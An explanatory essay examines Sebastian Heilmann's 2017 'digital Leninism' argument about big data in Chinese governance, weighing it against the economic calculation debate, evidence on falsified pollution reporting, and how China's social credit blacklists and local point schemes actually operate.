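# Sebastian Heilmann's 2017 argument that big data reshapes Chinese governance

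## What Heilmann argued in 2017

In September 2017 the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann published an opinion article in the Financial Times about how big data was affecting government in China. Big data are very large, constantly updated sets of records that computers analyse. According to Heilmann, China's leaders were combining such records with algorithms to build a feedback and control system. The system would track what firms, citizens and authorities did, and correct them when they strayed from the leadership's wishes. He called the project "digital Leninism" and saw it as a challenge to market economies and liberal democracies.

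The account below is based on what others reported in the months after the article appeared and on Heilmann's own talks, interviews and essays from 2016 to 2018, not on the text of the article. It distinguishes between these two kinds of source.

### The scholar and the party-state

Heilmann has been a professor at the University of Trier since 1999, and from 2013 to August 2018 he was the founding director of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. In much of his earlier research, he examined why the Chinese Communist Party kept power after 1989, when its counterparts in Eastern Europe lost it. He credited the Party's decades of experimentation, in which it let provinces and cities try out reforms, watched the results and turned the successes into national policy.

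China is a party-state, meaning the Communist Party directs the government, the courts, the army and much of the economy. The Party is Leninist in that it is a disciplined hierarchy and allows no organised rival. The China scholar Rogier Creemers explains in *Cyber-Leninism* (2017) that the doctrine of "democratic centralism" leaves little room even for loyal opposition once the leadership has set the party line.

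Xi Jinping, who took over the Party in 2012, set out to tighten this hierarchy. Under what he calls "top-level design", the centre sets policy comprehensively and the rest of the state carries it out. In June 2016 Heilmann thought this change dangerous. His introduction to Heilmann and Stepan's *China's Core Executive* (2016), a MERICS collection of essays, describes local officials who had stopped experimenting. Xi still praised pilot schemes in public, but during his disciplinary campaigns officials had no credible reason to take the political risk. Announced reforms stalled while ministries and provinces waited to see what was safe. Heilmann wrote that further centralisation would make the system more fragile and less able to learn from its mistakes.

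The 2017 argument is easiest to understand in light of that warning. A leadership that no longer hears from bold local officials needs another way to find out what works and who disobeys, and digital records offer one. This link is an inference, since Heilmann does not put it in those words in his statements of 2017 and 2018, but it would explain why a scholar of policy experiments took such an interest in data.

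The Chinese government had already published its big data policy when Heilmann wrote. Big data first appeared in a government work report in March 2014. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an outline for developing it in August 2015, and the industry ministry followed with a plan for the big data industry in December 2016. Heilmann's article came out a few weeks before the 19th Party Congress of October 2017, the five-yearly meeting that opened Xi's second term. James Kynge reported in the Financial Times that Xi offered China's system to developing nations at the congress as "a new choice".

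### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, someone measures a result, compares it with a target and uses the difference to correct the next action. A thermostat controls room temperature this way. Heilmann applied the idea to a whole country.

In the abstract of his talk "Leninism Upgraded", quoted in ChinaSource's *Digital Leninism*, Heilmann starts from the fact that financial and communication activities increasingly take place online. When people or firms repay a loan, send a message or buy a train ticket online, they leave a record that no inspector has to go out and collect.

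Next, the state gains access to the records. Chinese rules had already made this much easier. Users had to register online accounts and mobile phones under their real names, Creemers notes, which ties the data to identifiable people. China Media Project's *Big Data, Big Concerns* (July 2017) described local police who could check ticket purchases against national identity databases in real time. Companies held the rest of the data, and Andrew Browne (2017), in a Wall Street Journal column on Xi's plans, described a project that required Alibaba and Tencent, the e-commerce and messaging giants, to pass large amounts of consumer data to state hubs.

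Algorithms then compare the records with a norm, such as a legal duty, an emission limit or an industrial goal. In his abstract, Heilmann refers to "regularly updated data profiles of all companies and citizens". The updating matters as much as the coverage, because a planner with daily updates can notice a deviation in time to act, instead of finding it in annual statistics after the year is over.

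The last step is correction, and Heilmann's main example was the social credit system, China's collection of records, blacklists, ratings and penalties meant to make firms, people and officials obey laws and meet obligations. As he described it, a rating could affect anything from a loan application to a seat on a plane or train. The person or firm then changes their behavior, which produces new data, and the cycle starts again.

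Choosing the targets that the system enforces is the least technical part of the scheme. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?*, an online discussion among China specialists, thought it might also be the hardest part. To judge by a later reply, this was apparently Creemers. To reward good behaviour and punish bad, the authorities must decide what counts as each and how much weight it carries. The Party had long faced the same problem in grading its own officials and had not solved it. Computing power does not help with these decisions, and an algorithm enforces even a badly chosen target very efficiently.

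### The economy, society and the democracies

One of the three conclusions Heilmann drew from the loop was that the party-state could steer the economy in real time. Browne gives the fullest contemporary account of this, but most of it is Browne's own description of the programme Heilmann had named. Sensors and cameras would monitor robots, 3-D printers and driverless vehicles and measure their performance against industrial goals. Data feeds from companies would let regulators see credit flows, investment flows and fraud as they happened. Algorithms would use this data to adjust economic policy, keep markets steady and prevent speculative bubbles.

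Browne contrasted the plan with the failures of older planners, such as the Soviet quota for chandeliers. The quota was set in tons, which measured weight, not usefulness, so factories made chandeliers too heavy to hang. The hope is that big data now lets the state measure far more of what it cares about. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, compared the role of data in economic management to that of an X-ray or CT scan in medicine, and predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next thirty years. An old objection from economists, known as the calculation problem, is that planners cannot gather and use the knowledge that market prices convey.

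Heilmann concluded that the regulation of society would become continuous. Leng's *In China, big data is watching you* reports his interview with the South China Morning Post, in which he said the social credit system went beyond what George Orwell had imagined in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* because "it's a daily update, something that constantly moves with you". He seems to mean that a rating stays with people when they next apply for a loan or travel, whereas Orwell's telescreens watch them where they are.

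The interview probably came later than the Financial Times article. The newspaper's page shows no date. Leng introduces Heilmann as president of MERICS, so the conversation took place before September 2018. The interview's remark that Leninist discipline is a "tight fit" with the new technology also appears almost word for word in an essay he published in May 2018.

The abstract and the interview also differ in tone. According to the abstract, Chinese regulators "aim at" compiling scores for every market participant. In the interview, the system has become "a perfect kind of control mechanism". By Leng's own account, however, it was not due to be in place nationwide until 2020, so the comparison with Orwell was with a planned system.

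Browne quotes Heilmann as writing that the planning experiment "presents a fundamental challenge to democratic political systems". Browne does not name his source, though the timing and the subject fit the Financial Times article. Heilmann's reasoning is easier to follow in his essay of 2 May 2018 for the Nikkei Asian Review, which appears on the MERICS website as *Facing up to China's state-led tech revolution*.

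Heilmann argued that government, technology companies, financiers and consumers in China either push for unrestrained, centralised data collection or passively go along with it. Democracies divide power and worry about privacy, transparency and competition, so their data stay scattered. He wrote that the Chinese arrangement "may turn out to have a systemic advantage" in an age of artificial intelligence. He thought it could also hurt democracies through exports. Chinese systems for managing traffic, cities and security address problems that many governments have, and he expected them to appeal to developing and emerging countries whatever their form of government.

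This part of the argument depends on the others. If data do not improve the steering of an economy, the systemic advantage shrinks to better policing, which might keep the Party in power without making the system much more attractive to others. The essay's evidence is also mostly about technology companies. It cites Huawei's coming 5G networks, Chinese electric mobility at a Las Vegas trade fair, and a forecast by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that China could overtake the United States in artificial intelligence within a decade. These are signs of technical strength, but none is an example of the state measuring something, correcting it and getting a better result.

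### What was new in the argument

Much of Heilmann's argument had appeared the year before in the MERICS volume he edited with Stepan. For a chapter on what they called "IT-backed authoritarianism", Mirjam Meissner and Jost Wübbeke reviewed more than forty government documents on social credit from 2014 and 2015. They described a plan for a single platform that would combine records from courts, schools, hospitals and traffic monitoring with data from online shops and social media. Every person and company would have a unique number. A firm might then lose its chance at a public contract because an employee drove too fast, or because live monitoring showed that it had missed an emission target.

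Meissner and Wübbeke also explained why this would strengthen Beijing in particular. Algorithms can apply the Party's criteria around the clock and make the centre less dependent on local officials, courts and police, which leaves less room for bias and bribery. Provinces and companies would receive some data back as a reward for sharing their own, but only the central state would hold the complete set, which would shift power to it. However, Meissner and Wübbeke doubted whether China had the technical means to do this, and they expected ministries and provinces to recognise that they would lose power by handing over their data.

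Heilmann's 2017 argument went further than Meissner and Wübbeke's 2016 chapter in two ways. They treated the economy mainly as a matter of making companies obey rules, whereas digital Leninism, in Browne's account, also includes managing credit, investment and growth. They also expected other authoritarian countries to copy the system, but thought perfect enforcement would bring stagnation to China in the long term, since people who never dare to break a norm rarely come up with anything new. Heilmann came to take seriously the possibility that discipline and data together might instead outperform open societies.

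The closest parallel outside MERICS is Creemers's chapter, published the same year under a very similar title. Creemers begins much further back, in imperial China, and argues that Confucian and Leninist rule share the belief that those who have mastered the correct doctrine should lead, and that all legitimate interests can ultimately be harmonised. Both also struggle to get distant localities to carry out the centre's will, and digital technology offers a new way to address that problem.

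Observers had often likened the Chinese internet to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's circular prison, where inmates behave because an unseen watchman may be looking. Creemers thinks the system is becoming more active, with the state gathering information, processing it and using the results to intervene in social and economic life. He calls this a "panspectron", a word he borrows from the writer Branden Hookway. Computer code can nudge people into compliance or make unwanted acts impossible. Confucian officials had to persuade people, but Creemers observes that these tools make consent unnecessary.

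That closely resembles Heilmann's loop, but Creemers is more doubtful about where it leads. He compares Leninism to emergency surgery because it suits a crisis with one overriding goal but copes badly with a prosperous society in which many interests have to be balanced. Its constant need for an enemy can politicise harmless matters and antagonise people who would have stayed quiet. The few senior officials who control the apparatus may also become a danger to the leadership, as the former security chief Zhou Yongkang did. More data would not obviously fix these faults, which lie in the organisation that the technology is supposed to serve.

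The underlying question also predated Heilmann's argument. In November 2016 the political scientist Jinghan Zeng asked in *China's date with big data* whether big data would strengthen or threaten authoritarian rule, and described a move towards a "Big Brother 2.0" model. Heilmann's contribution was mostly to combine economic planning, social control and the contest with the West in one argument and give it a memorable name.

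### The phrase after 2017

The name "digital Leninism" may be older than the Financial Times article. An event listing, USC U.S.-China Institute's *Critical issues Confronting China Series* (2017), shows that Heilmann gave a talk called "Leninism Upgraded" at Harvard on 22 March 2017, six months earlier. The listing has no abstract. After the October congress, ChinaSource quoted an abstract that uses the name, but it called the talk recent, so the abstract may belong to a later delivery of the same lecture.

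Either way, the term was in use within weeks. MERICS posted Heilmann's "Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance" on 2 October. On 17 October, the eve of the congress, the anthropologist Magnus Fiskesjö shared it on a scholarly mailing list, in a post titled *Digital authoritarianism/Leninism*, and remarked that some were now using the term for China's new system (Fiskesjö, 2017). By 15 December, a newsletter for China analysts had run the headline *Get ready for Digital Leninism* (Trivium China, 2017).

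The phrase's meaning narrowed as it spread. Fiskesjö attached it to a BBC report on censorship, Trivium China to a magazine article on social credit, and ChinaSource to high-tech surveillance in general. These uses mostly left out economic steering, which took up much of Browne's column. Economic steering reappeared in a later Financial Times report, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *China and Big Tech*, which quoted a view closer to what Heilmann had meant. Andrew Gilholm of the consultancy Control Risks said the project was "not only about the big brother stuff". He said Beijing could use digital administration instead of elections to rein in local corruption, and data instead of privatisation to boost competition.

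Heilmann's older work gave others a reason to doubt how unified the system was. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, applied his 2008 model of policy experiments to social credit. It counted more than thirty local governments running pilots, with different scoring methods and uses for the scores. That looks much more like the improvised policymaking he described in his earlier books than a single system run from Beijing.

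Heilmann's view changed more before the Financial Times article than after it. In a May 2018 MERICS essay, he recalled that two years earlier many China watchers had expected Xi's tightening to stifle innovation, an expectation his own 2016 introduction shared. He now wrote that Xi's approach had not seemed to stand in the way, "so far at least". Some of his earlier worry remains in the essay, where he contrasts Deng Xiaoping, who left room for unorthodox ideas from below, with Xi, who concentrates on optimising what the leadership has already chosen. No later restatement or revision of the thesis has come to light. This is only weak evidence that he still holds it, since he left MERICS in summer 2018 and has worked mainly on trade, supply chains and geopolitics since 2019.

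## Whether data and algorithms can steer an economy

### The case for planning with data

To steer an economy, a state must turn what it observes into better decisions about credit, investment and production. Jack Ma believed that data would make this possible. *Will "Big Data" Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*, an article on Mises Wire, a site that promotes free-market economics, quotes his forecast of a larger planned economy. With so much data, Ma said, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". He had some grounds for confidence, since Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay record an enormous number of purchases. But he did not explain in that passage how a planner would use the records, and he expected the theory to take another thirty years.

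*Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (Wang and Li, 2017), which offered an earlier theory by two Chinese economists, goes back to a proposal that the Polish economist Oskar Lange made in 1936. Lange wanted a central planning board to set prices and make every factory manager use them. The board would raise a good's price if it ran short and lower it if stocks piled up. This is a feedback loop much like Heilmann's, with the shortage or surplus as the error to correct. The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that such trial and error would require millions of figures and equations, and that the board would have to start again whenever conditions changed.

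Wang and Li believe that technology has removed much of this difficulty. A planner with online records can follow demand as it happens and see the tastes of small groups of customers, whom mass producers tend to ignore.

In Wang and Li's design, the state controls three internet companies, one each for data, online trade and finance. Private and state-owned producers compete for customers on these platforms. Producers make some goods to order. For mass-market goods, the platforms forecast demand from people's purchases, browsing, travel and income. They then publish a constantly updated index of supply and demand, along with monthly, quarterly and annual guides that producers consult when deciding what to make. Wang and Li compare the arrangement to a state-owned airport, where the authorities assign take-off and landing times but the airlines compete for passengers.

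Wang and Li's proposal is more modest than Ma's forecast suggests. They mostly defend better forecasting for firms that still buy and sell at market prices. They call the market economy the most innovative system so far and think socialist countries have to keep one to compete. They expect some overproduction to continue, and they admit that their scheme needs further theoretical proof.

### Hayek's objection

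The calculation problem goes back to 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state without free markets would have no real prices and therefore no way to compare costs. His student Friedrich Hayek turned this into an argument about knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepts that experts can collect scientific knowledge, but argues that much economic knowledge concerns a particular time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statisticians have to lump such cases together, and so lose the differences that matter for the decision.

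Prices pass on some of this knowledge in a very compact form. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Buyers then use less tin or switch to a substitute, without needing to know why it became scarce.

Wang and Li reply that big data can find and use even this scattered, unspoken knowledge. A shipping platform can now record the free space on every vessel and update it by the minute, which no statistical office could do in 1945. This weakens Hayek's objection where it rests on the crudeness of statistics.

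Hayek's later version is harder to answer. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a way of finding out things that nobody would otherwise know. People cannot give a government agency a full list of their useful skills, because they discover some of them only when the market shows what others will pay for. The same goes for products. However many sales Taobao records, the data show only what customers chose from the goods on offer at the prices of the day, and include no purchases of a product that no one has yet tried to sell.

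Hayek also conceded that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter most, because that would require knowing in advance what competition was supposed to discover. He relied on a broad comparison between societies that use competition and those that do not. He therefore identified what is missing from the planner's records, but did not prove that a state with good data must always do worse than a market.

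New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* summarises an argument made by some writers on the left, that if Amazon and Walmart can plan on a huge scale, socialists should be able to as well. But Amazon buys most of what it needs at prices it does not set alone, and it loses customers if it plans badly. A planner for a whole country has neither check. Even Mises Wire accepts that new technology may help Jack Ma run his own businesses. The New Left Review essay also mentions the opposite worry, that investors now subsidise digital services so heavily that prices no longer reflect costs, which would weaken the market's own signals.

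Chinese officials can use both prices and data feeds. Browne observed in 2017 that markets already set most Chinese prices and that the shortages typical of planned economies had disappeared. The question is whether the extra data improve the state's interventions in an economy that already has markets. Browne's first doubt was about data overload, since information is much easier to collect than to analyse intelligently. Better software can reduce that problem, but it cannot make up for false data or a foolish goal.

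### False reports and bad targets

Suppose a planner wants a province to produce 100 units of some good. The province produces 80, but local officials add 10 to every figure they send to Beijing, so the planner sees 90 and orders 10 more units. Output rises to 90, the officials report 100, and the planner stops, even though the province is still 10 units short.

More generally, if the target is *T* and officials overstate output by *b*, true output settles at *T* − *b*. Daily reports would get the province to 90 sooner but would not raise output beyond that. A planner who knew about the exaggeration could raise the target to 110, but a higher target gives officials more reason to exaggerate, and the amount may differ between provinces.

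A sensor on the production line that sent its readings straight to Beijing would fix this fault. The planner would see a reading of 90 and notice the missing 10 units, and output would reach 100. But the sensor would not show whether anyone wanted 100 units. If buyers wanted only 70, the factory would produce 30 units too many, instead of 20 under false reporting. Accurate measurement makes a bad target more harmful because officials can no longer quietly miss it.

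A sensor also misses whatever it does not measure. An accurate scale would not have made the Soviet chandeliers any more useful.

### A test with air pollution

China has tried this kind of repair on a large scale. Local environmental bureaus used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central authority, which did not validate them. Officials' promotion depended on meeting important targets, which had come to include reducing air pollution, so they had a motive to leave out very polluted hours or report lower numbers. By November 2014, the government had moved cities in stages to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time and raises an alert when neighbouring stations disagree.

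Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to test for false reporting. They studied PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so new equipment could not explain a sudden jump in readings. They found the date of each city's switch in news reports and compared readings just before and after it, allowing for season and weather.

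Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average reading after the switch. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from American consulates in five cities showed a jump, so the air itself had apparently not become dirtier. In a separate comparison with cities that had not yet switched, the higher readings lasted through the following year.

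Cities might have timed the switch for a convenient season to hide their earlier false reports. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at 84 cities that switched on the official deadline, and found an even larger increase of 57 micrograms.

Only some cities had been hiding pollution. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate test, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimate was above 75 micrograms. The average across the 74 was 28.9 micrograms, but it falls to 17.1 when more precise estimates get more weight, so the 35% figure may be too high for a typical city. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more.

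Officials also seem to have concentrated on the number that affected their careers. PM10 determined the level of the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Nitrogen dioxide mattered much less, and its reported levels rose by only 6% after the switch. Reported levels of sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

This is strong evidence that direct measurement can reduce false reporting, but pollution is an easy case for a planner. Everyone agrees on what a microgram of dust is and that less is better, whereas no instrument can measure the right amount of steel to produce or the best use of a loan. Greenstone and colleagues think reliable data helped China clean up its air, but their test measures only how much the data improved, not how much cleaner the air became as a result.

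Some of the benefit may have come from how residents used the data. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20%. The government was also telling the public more about pollution at the time, which may explain part of the increase. Still, letting people learn that the air is bad and decide for themselves whether to buy a mask is closer to Hayek's idea of giving individuals the information they need than to central planning.

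People can still interfere with the air around a sensor that reports in real time, for instance by spraying water near it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines a reform in which the central government transferred the operation and maintenance of the stations from local authorities to private firms. The reform made it harder for local governments to manipulate the data directly, but it raised a new concern that they might win over the firms.

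### What China has built

Governments can use economic data to monitor, to regulate or to plan. Monitoring means finding out what firms and markets are doing. Targeted regulation means acting on particular cases, such as by fining a polluter or refusing a company a subsidy. Planning is much more ambitious, because the state decides how much the economy should produce and where investment should go. The pollution network is a monitoring system, though its readings can also guide regulation.

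An official told Kynge that the big e-commerce companies had to share their data with China's central bank, which passed them on to about fifty state-owned banks. The resulting database covered about 400 million people, including their payment histories and social contacts. The official said bad household debts had fallen sharply since the system began. Such records might well help banks lend more carefully, but the official was praising the state's own system, and other changes in lending could also have reduced bad debts. The example shows banks judging individual borrowers better, which is a different task from deciding how much credit the whole economy needs.

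Cities have built a more general system. They began setting up big data bureaus in 2015, and 79 cities had one by October 2018. *The big data bureau*, by Lin and Wang, draws on interviews with 14 officials in four cities between September 2020 and January 2021. Each bureau runs a main platform, to which all city departments are supposed to upload their records. If the city's leaders approve, a department can then download the records it needs for a particular task to its own smaller platform.

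One use was a loan scheme for small businesses that had too little property to offer as security. Banks could see on a shared platform whether a firm had broken the law or a contract, and whether it had paid its utility bills and insurance contributions on time. If the firm failed to repay, the bank reported this on the same platform. By January 2021 the scheme operated in 382 cities. It gives banks information they lacked and helps them make their own lending decisions. Company credit ratings in the social credit system use similar records.

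Hangzhou used its data to hand out subsidies after the first coronavirus lockdown. Business owners had previously waited weeks or months while several offices checked their documents. On a website the city launched in March 2020, a computer confirmed within minutes whether a firm qualified and then transferred the money. By July the site listed 152 subsidy schemes and had paid out 2.1 billion yuan. This comes closest to planning because subsidies influence what firms produce, but officials had already designed the schemes, and the computer only checked which firms met the conditions. Lin and Wang do not show that the subsidies went to the firms that could make the best use of them.

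China set up a National Data Administration in 2023. It may make data sharing easier, but its existence doesn't show that anyone uses the data to plan production. Drinhausen and Lee, in *The CCP in 2021*, describe a broader ambition, in which agencies pool their data so that computers can predict and prevent risks, including economic ones. That would go beyond monitoring individual firms, but officials would still have to decide how to respond to a warning of a coming crisis.

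These examples are good evidence of monitoring and fairly good evidence of targeted regulation. None shows the state using algorithms to set output or direct investment across the economy, and none shows better growth as a result. Most date from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how officials now use far more capable AI.

### Agencies and companies that keep their data

Even the simpler uses depend on departments handing over their records. Most Chinese departments answer both to the unit above them in their own field and to the government of their own city or province. A city court, which answers mainly to higher courts, may not want to give its files to the city government, and a city's civil affairs department may not want to share its files with the province. As a result, an environmental bureau can fine a company while the market supervision bureau rates it excellent. The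 government has been trying to fix such problems since the 1990s, and Lin and Wang conclude that the new bureaus have only partly solved them.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission met the same resistance from its own departments. In 2014 it ordered a big data system to catch insider trading, but the project fell well behind schedule. Laskai's *China’s Big Data Push Runs Into Orwell and Red Tape* quotes the commission's then chairman, Xiao Gang, complaining in 2015 that some departments were "creating all kinds of excuses" to delay integrating their data. The commission had a clear goal and authority over its own staff, so coordination among ministries and provinces is likely to be harder still.

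Companies have their own reasons to resist. China's food and drug regulator required drug traders to use an Alibaba platform that tracked every prescription medicine sold in the country. The platform could have helped curb widespread counterfeiting, but the pharmaceutical industry pushed back, and critics saw a conflict of interest in Alibaba's role. In February 2016 the regulator withdrew from the partnership.

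The state can try to overcome such resistance by taking more control of the companies that hold the data. Browne reported that regulators wanted the biggest technology companies to give the government a 1% stake and decision-making powers. He saw this as a sign of bureaucratic overreach, which was his second doubt about the project. He thought technology bosses would lose their enthusiasm for planning if Party officials began giving orders on their boards. He also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that the elites who run centralised economies feel threatened by the political disruption innovation brings. Ma's data came from companies that grew by competing for customers. If officials take over these companies' decisions, the state may get more complete records, but the companies may discover less.

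## The social credit system: what was predicted and what was built

### The expectation for 2020

Like Heilmann, many observers in 2017 expected that by 2020 the social credit system would keep constantly updated ratings of every citizen, company and public authority in China. *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* (Liang, Das and colleagues, 2018) stated that the system was on track to cover 1.4 billion people by 2020, and that scores would determine access to education, markets and tax deductions.

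The strongest basis for this expectation was a planning outline for 2014 to 2020, which the State Council issued in 2014. It covered the conduct of government, business, society and the courts. *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang 2017) describes the work that followed. The government divided the project into 84 areas of responsibility, and 46 Party and state bodies sat on the committee that coordinated it. The government also began to replace the different numbers that agencies had used for the same firm with a single 18-digit number.

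The State Council also picked 43 cities and districts to try out new methods. In Shanghai, residents could enter their identity number in an app called Honest Shanghai and within 24 hours receive a rating of "very good", "good" or "bad", which the city based on government records. Joining was voluntary, and a bad rating carried no penalty. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave residents points and a grade from AAA to D, took points away for offences such as running a red light, and made dealings with the bureaucracy easier or harder depending on the grade.

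Daum points out in *Untrustworthy* that neither the 2014 outline nor any other high-level legal document on social credit mentions a social credit score. Observers had mistaken the most striking local experiments for part of the national plan. The outline contained no commitment to extend Rongcheng's scheme nationwide. Still, it was reasonable to think the scheme might spread, because China often turns successful local trials into national policy, as Heilmann had shown in his earlier work.

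### The parts of the system

Chinese policy documents use different words for financial credit information and moral trustworthiness, but Ohlberg and colleagues found that they do not always distinguish between the two. "Social credit" therefore covers several programmes, which different bodies run for different purposes.

Financial credit records are the most familiar of these. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs a credit reference centre that gives banks information on borrowers. Central Banking's *China launches ‘credit repair’ scheme to boost lending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the central bank offered to remove overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan from these records if people repaid them by the end of March 2026. It wanted to encourage household lending, an ordinary concern for a central bank.

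The system punishes mainly through blacklists. Courts list people and firms that defy a judgment, and regulators list firms for serious offences such as selling contaminated food. Under agreements between agencies, other departments then add their own penalties. In Daum's example, a company on the food regulator's blacklist may find it harder to get permission to run a securities business.

Company ratings are milder and usually apply within one field. A regulator may offer faster service to food producers with good records and inspect those with bad records more often. Tax and customs authorities also grade companies.

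Only a few cities give points to their residents. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts 19 such schemes among about 330 cities. It summarises research by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022 in a city of one million people that they call "Meritown". Every adult there starts with 1,000 points. The city has 124 rules for adding points and 265 for deducting them. People with the top grade get perks such as a discount on heating, while the police monitor those with the lowest.

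Meritown comes closest to what Heilmann expected in 2017, and shows how much such a scheme depends on local officials' judgment. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the data, but neighbourhood and village staff report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Officials set the rules and the points. A resident who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteer work. During the coronavirus pandemic, officials quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control.

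About two thirds of the offences on Meritown's list were already illegal, so for these the score adds little to existing punishments. The rest let officials penalize conduct that the law does not prohibit. A quarter of the 71 offences that immediately lower a person's grade are political, and most of the political ones involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. The city's own employees face the closest scrutiny. They can lose points for playing cards at work, and public servants must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion.

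Similar schemes exist in the countryside. *Rating villagers’ morality* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) examines one that uses a data system to score villagers' conduct.

Sesame Credit, a private service of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial, used methods closer to what many foreigners imagined. It calculated a score between 350 and 950 from online purchases, bill payments and social connections, and it did not publish the formula. People chose whether to join, and a good score let them rent a car or an electric bike without a deposit.

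The central bank allowed Sesame Credit and seven other companies to run trials in 2015 but later refused to license any of them. It said they failed to protect privacy, collected data irrelevant to credit and had conflicts of interest. The state thus withheld official status from the most algorithmic version of social credit. But the private and public parts did exchange data. In September 2016 the high court of Zhejiang province agreed to give Sesame Credit its records of judgment debtors, which the company would use in its scores and share with lenders, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019).

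### From an unpaid debt to the blacklist

The court blacklist affects far more people than the point schemes do. Suppose a court orders a shop owner to repay a 200,000 yuan loan, and he does not. The lender asks the court to enforce the judgment, and court staff look for money or property to seize.

Data analysis can help most at this stage. *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that the courts work with more than ten agencies, including the police ministry, the central bank and the civil aviation authority, to trace debtors and their assets. In 2025 the courts set up a single online platform to find hidden or transferred property sooner. A search there might reveal that the shop owner has moved his savings to a relative's account.

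A judge then has to decide whether the shop owner is able to pay. According to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018), the grounds for listing him include refusing to pay when he is able to, hiding property, forging evidence and breaking the rules on reporting his assets. The court may not list him for refusing to pay if it has already frozen enough of his property to cover the debt, or if he has given a sufficient guarantee. It can also give him one to three months' grace.

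The Supreme People's Court published nine example cases in July 2025 to help judges with this decision. *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025) reproduces the court's announcement and quotes an analysis by Daum, who had hoped for a clear procedure for determining what a debtor can afford. He found that the court instead told judges to weigh each debtor's assets and attitude, and to avoid destroying viable businesses.

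In one of the cases, a court temporarily lifted a debtor's restrictions because he said he had cancer and needed to travel for treatment. He then travelled repeatedly to Hong Kong and Macau to spend money and gamble. The court found out and passed on the evidence, and the authorities prosecuted him. A judge had first believed him and later reconsidered, and nothing in the court's account suggests that an algorithm made either decision.

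If the judge lists the shop owner, the court publishes his name, sex, age, identity number and details of his debt. Anyone can search for him online. Banks may refuse him loans, and he cannot bid for certain contracts. A separate court order on spending stops him from flying, staying in luxury hotels, buying property or sending his children to private schools. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), a court can also ban debtors from leaving mainland China.

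Computers make these restrictions effective on a large scale. By March 2018 the courts had blocked about 10.1 million purchases of plane tickets and about 3.9 million purchases of high-speed train tickets. A booking system only has to match the shop owner's identity number against a list, without predicting how he will behave.

Once the debtor pays, the court removes him from the list. It may also remove him if he carries out a settlement with the lender, if the lender asks for his removal and the court agrees, or if repeated searches find nothing to seize. If he can pay but refuses, he stays on the list indefinitely. For other offences, such as hiding property, the normal period is two years, and the court can add one to three years in serious cases.

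Other databases may take longer to update. In 2016 the central bank's Jiangsu branch handled nine complaints about credit records, most of them about court debtors. The complainants said they had paid and were no longer on the court's list, but their credit records still showed the old entry. Such complaints took an average of 35 days to process. Nine complaints are too few to show how common the problem was, but the delay is hard to reconcile with Heilmann's picture of ratings that change daily.

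The Supreme People's Court says that between October 2013 and June 2025, pressure from the list and the spending limits led debtors to pay or settle 17.1 million times. Some of these debtors would probably have paid or settled anyway, and the court does not compare them with similar debtors who faced no restrictions. The figure suggests that the penalties work, but it does not measure how well.

Courts have recently used the list less. They added about 2.46 million entries in 2024, 23% fewer than in 2023, and the total fell for the first time in ten years. The *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) reports a further fall of 5.2% in 2025. Courts still convicted 4,461 people that year of refusing to comply with judgments or enforcement orders.

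### How much of the system runs on algorithms

Ohlberg and colleagues identified much of this gap between plan and practice in a December 2017 study, which Heilmann's own institute published three months after his article. They found that national work was still at an early stage and consisted mainly of blacklists and efforts to make agencies share records. But they warned that if the state adopted even some of the pilots' methods nationwide and linked its databases, it could make the consequences of disobeying any policy unbearable.

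Researchers disagreed somewhat about what the system was for. Ohlberg and colleagues analysed Chinese news reports from the first half of 2017, which mostly presented social credit as a way to build integrity in society and government. Liang and colleagues analysed 165 government documents and 275 news reports, and concluded that the system dealt mainly with financial and commercial activities, and much less with political ones. Both findings can be right, because Chinese officials often describe ordinary business regulation in moral language. For example, a campaign for "integrity" may mean checking whether a factory has paid its workers.

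Liang and colleagues still expected the state to score everyone. Daum's more basic objection is that foreign writers use "social credit" as a name for everything the Chinese government does with data, although the system mostly brings together records that agencies already hold, such as fines and licences. In his view, this mistake draws attention away from real abuses, such as the surveillance in Xinjiang, and makes intrusive systems in other countries look acceptable by comparison. He also argues that it is best not to call the court blacklist social credit, because it is so different from the others.

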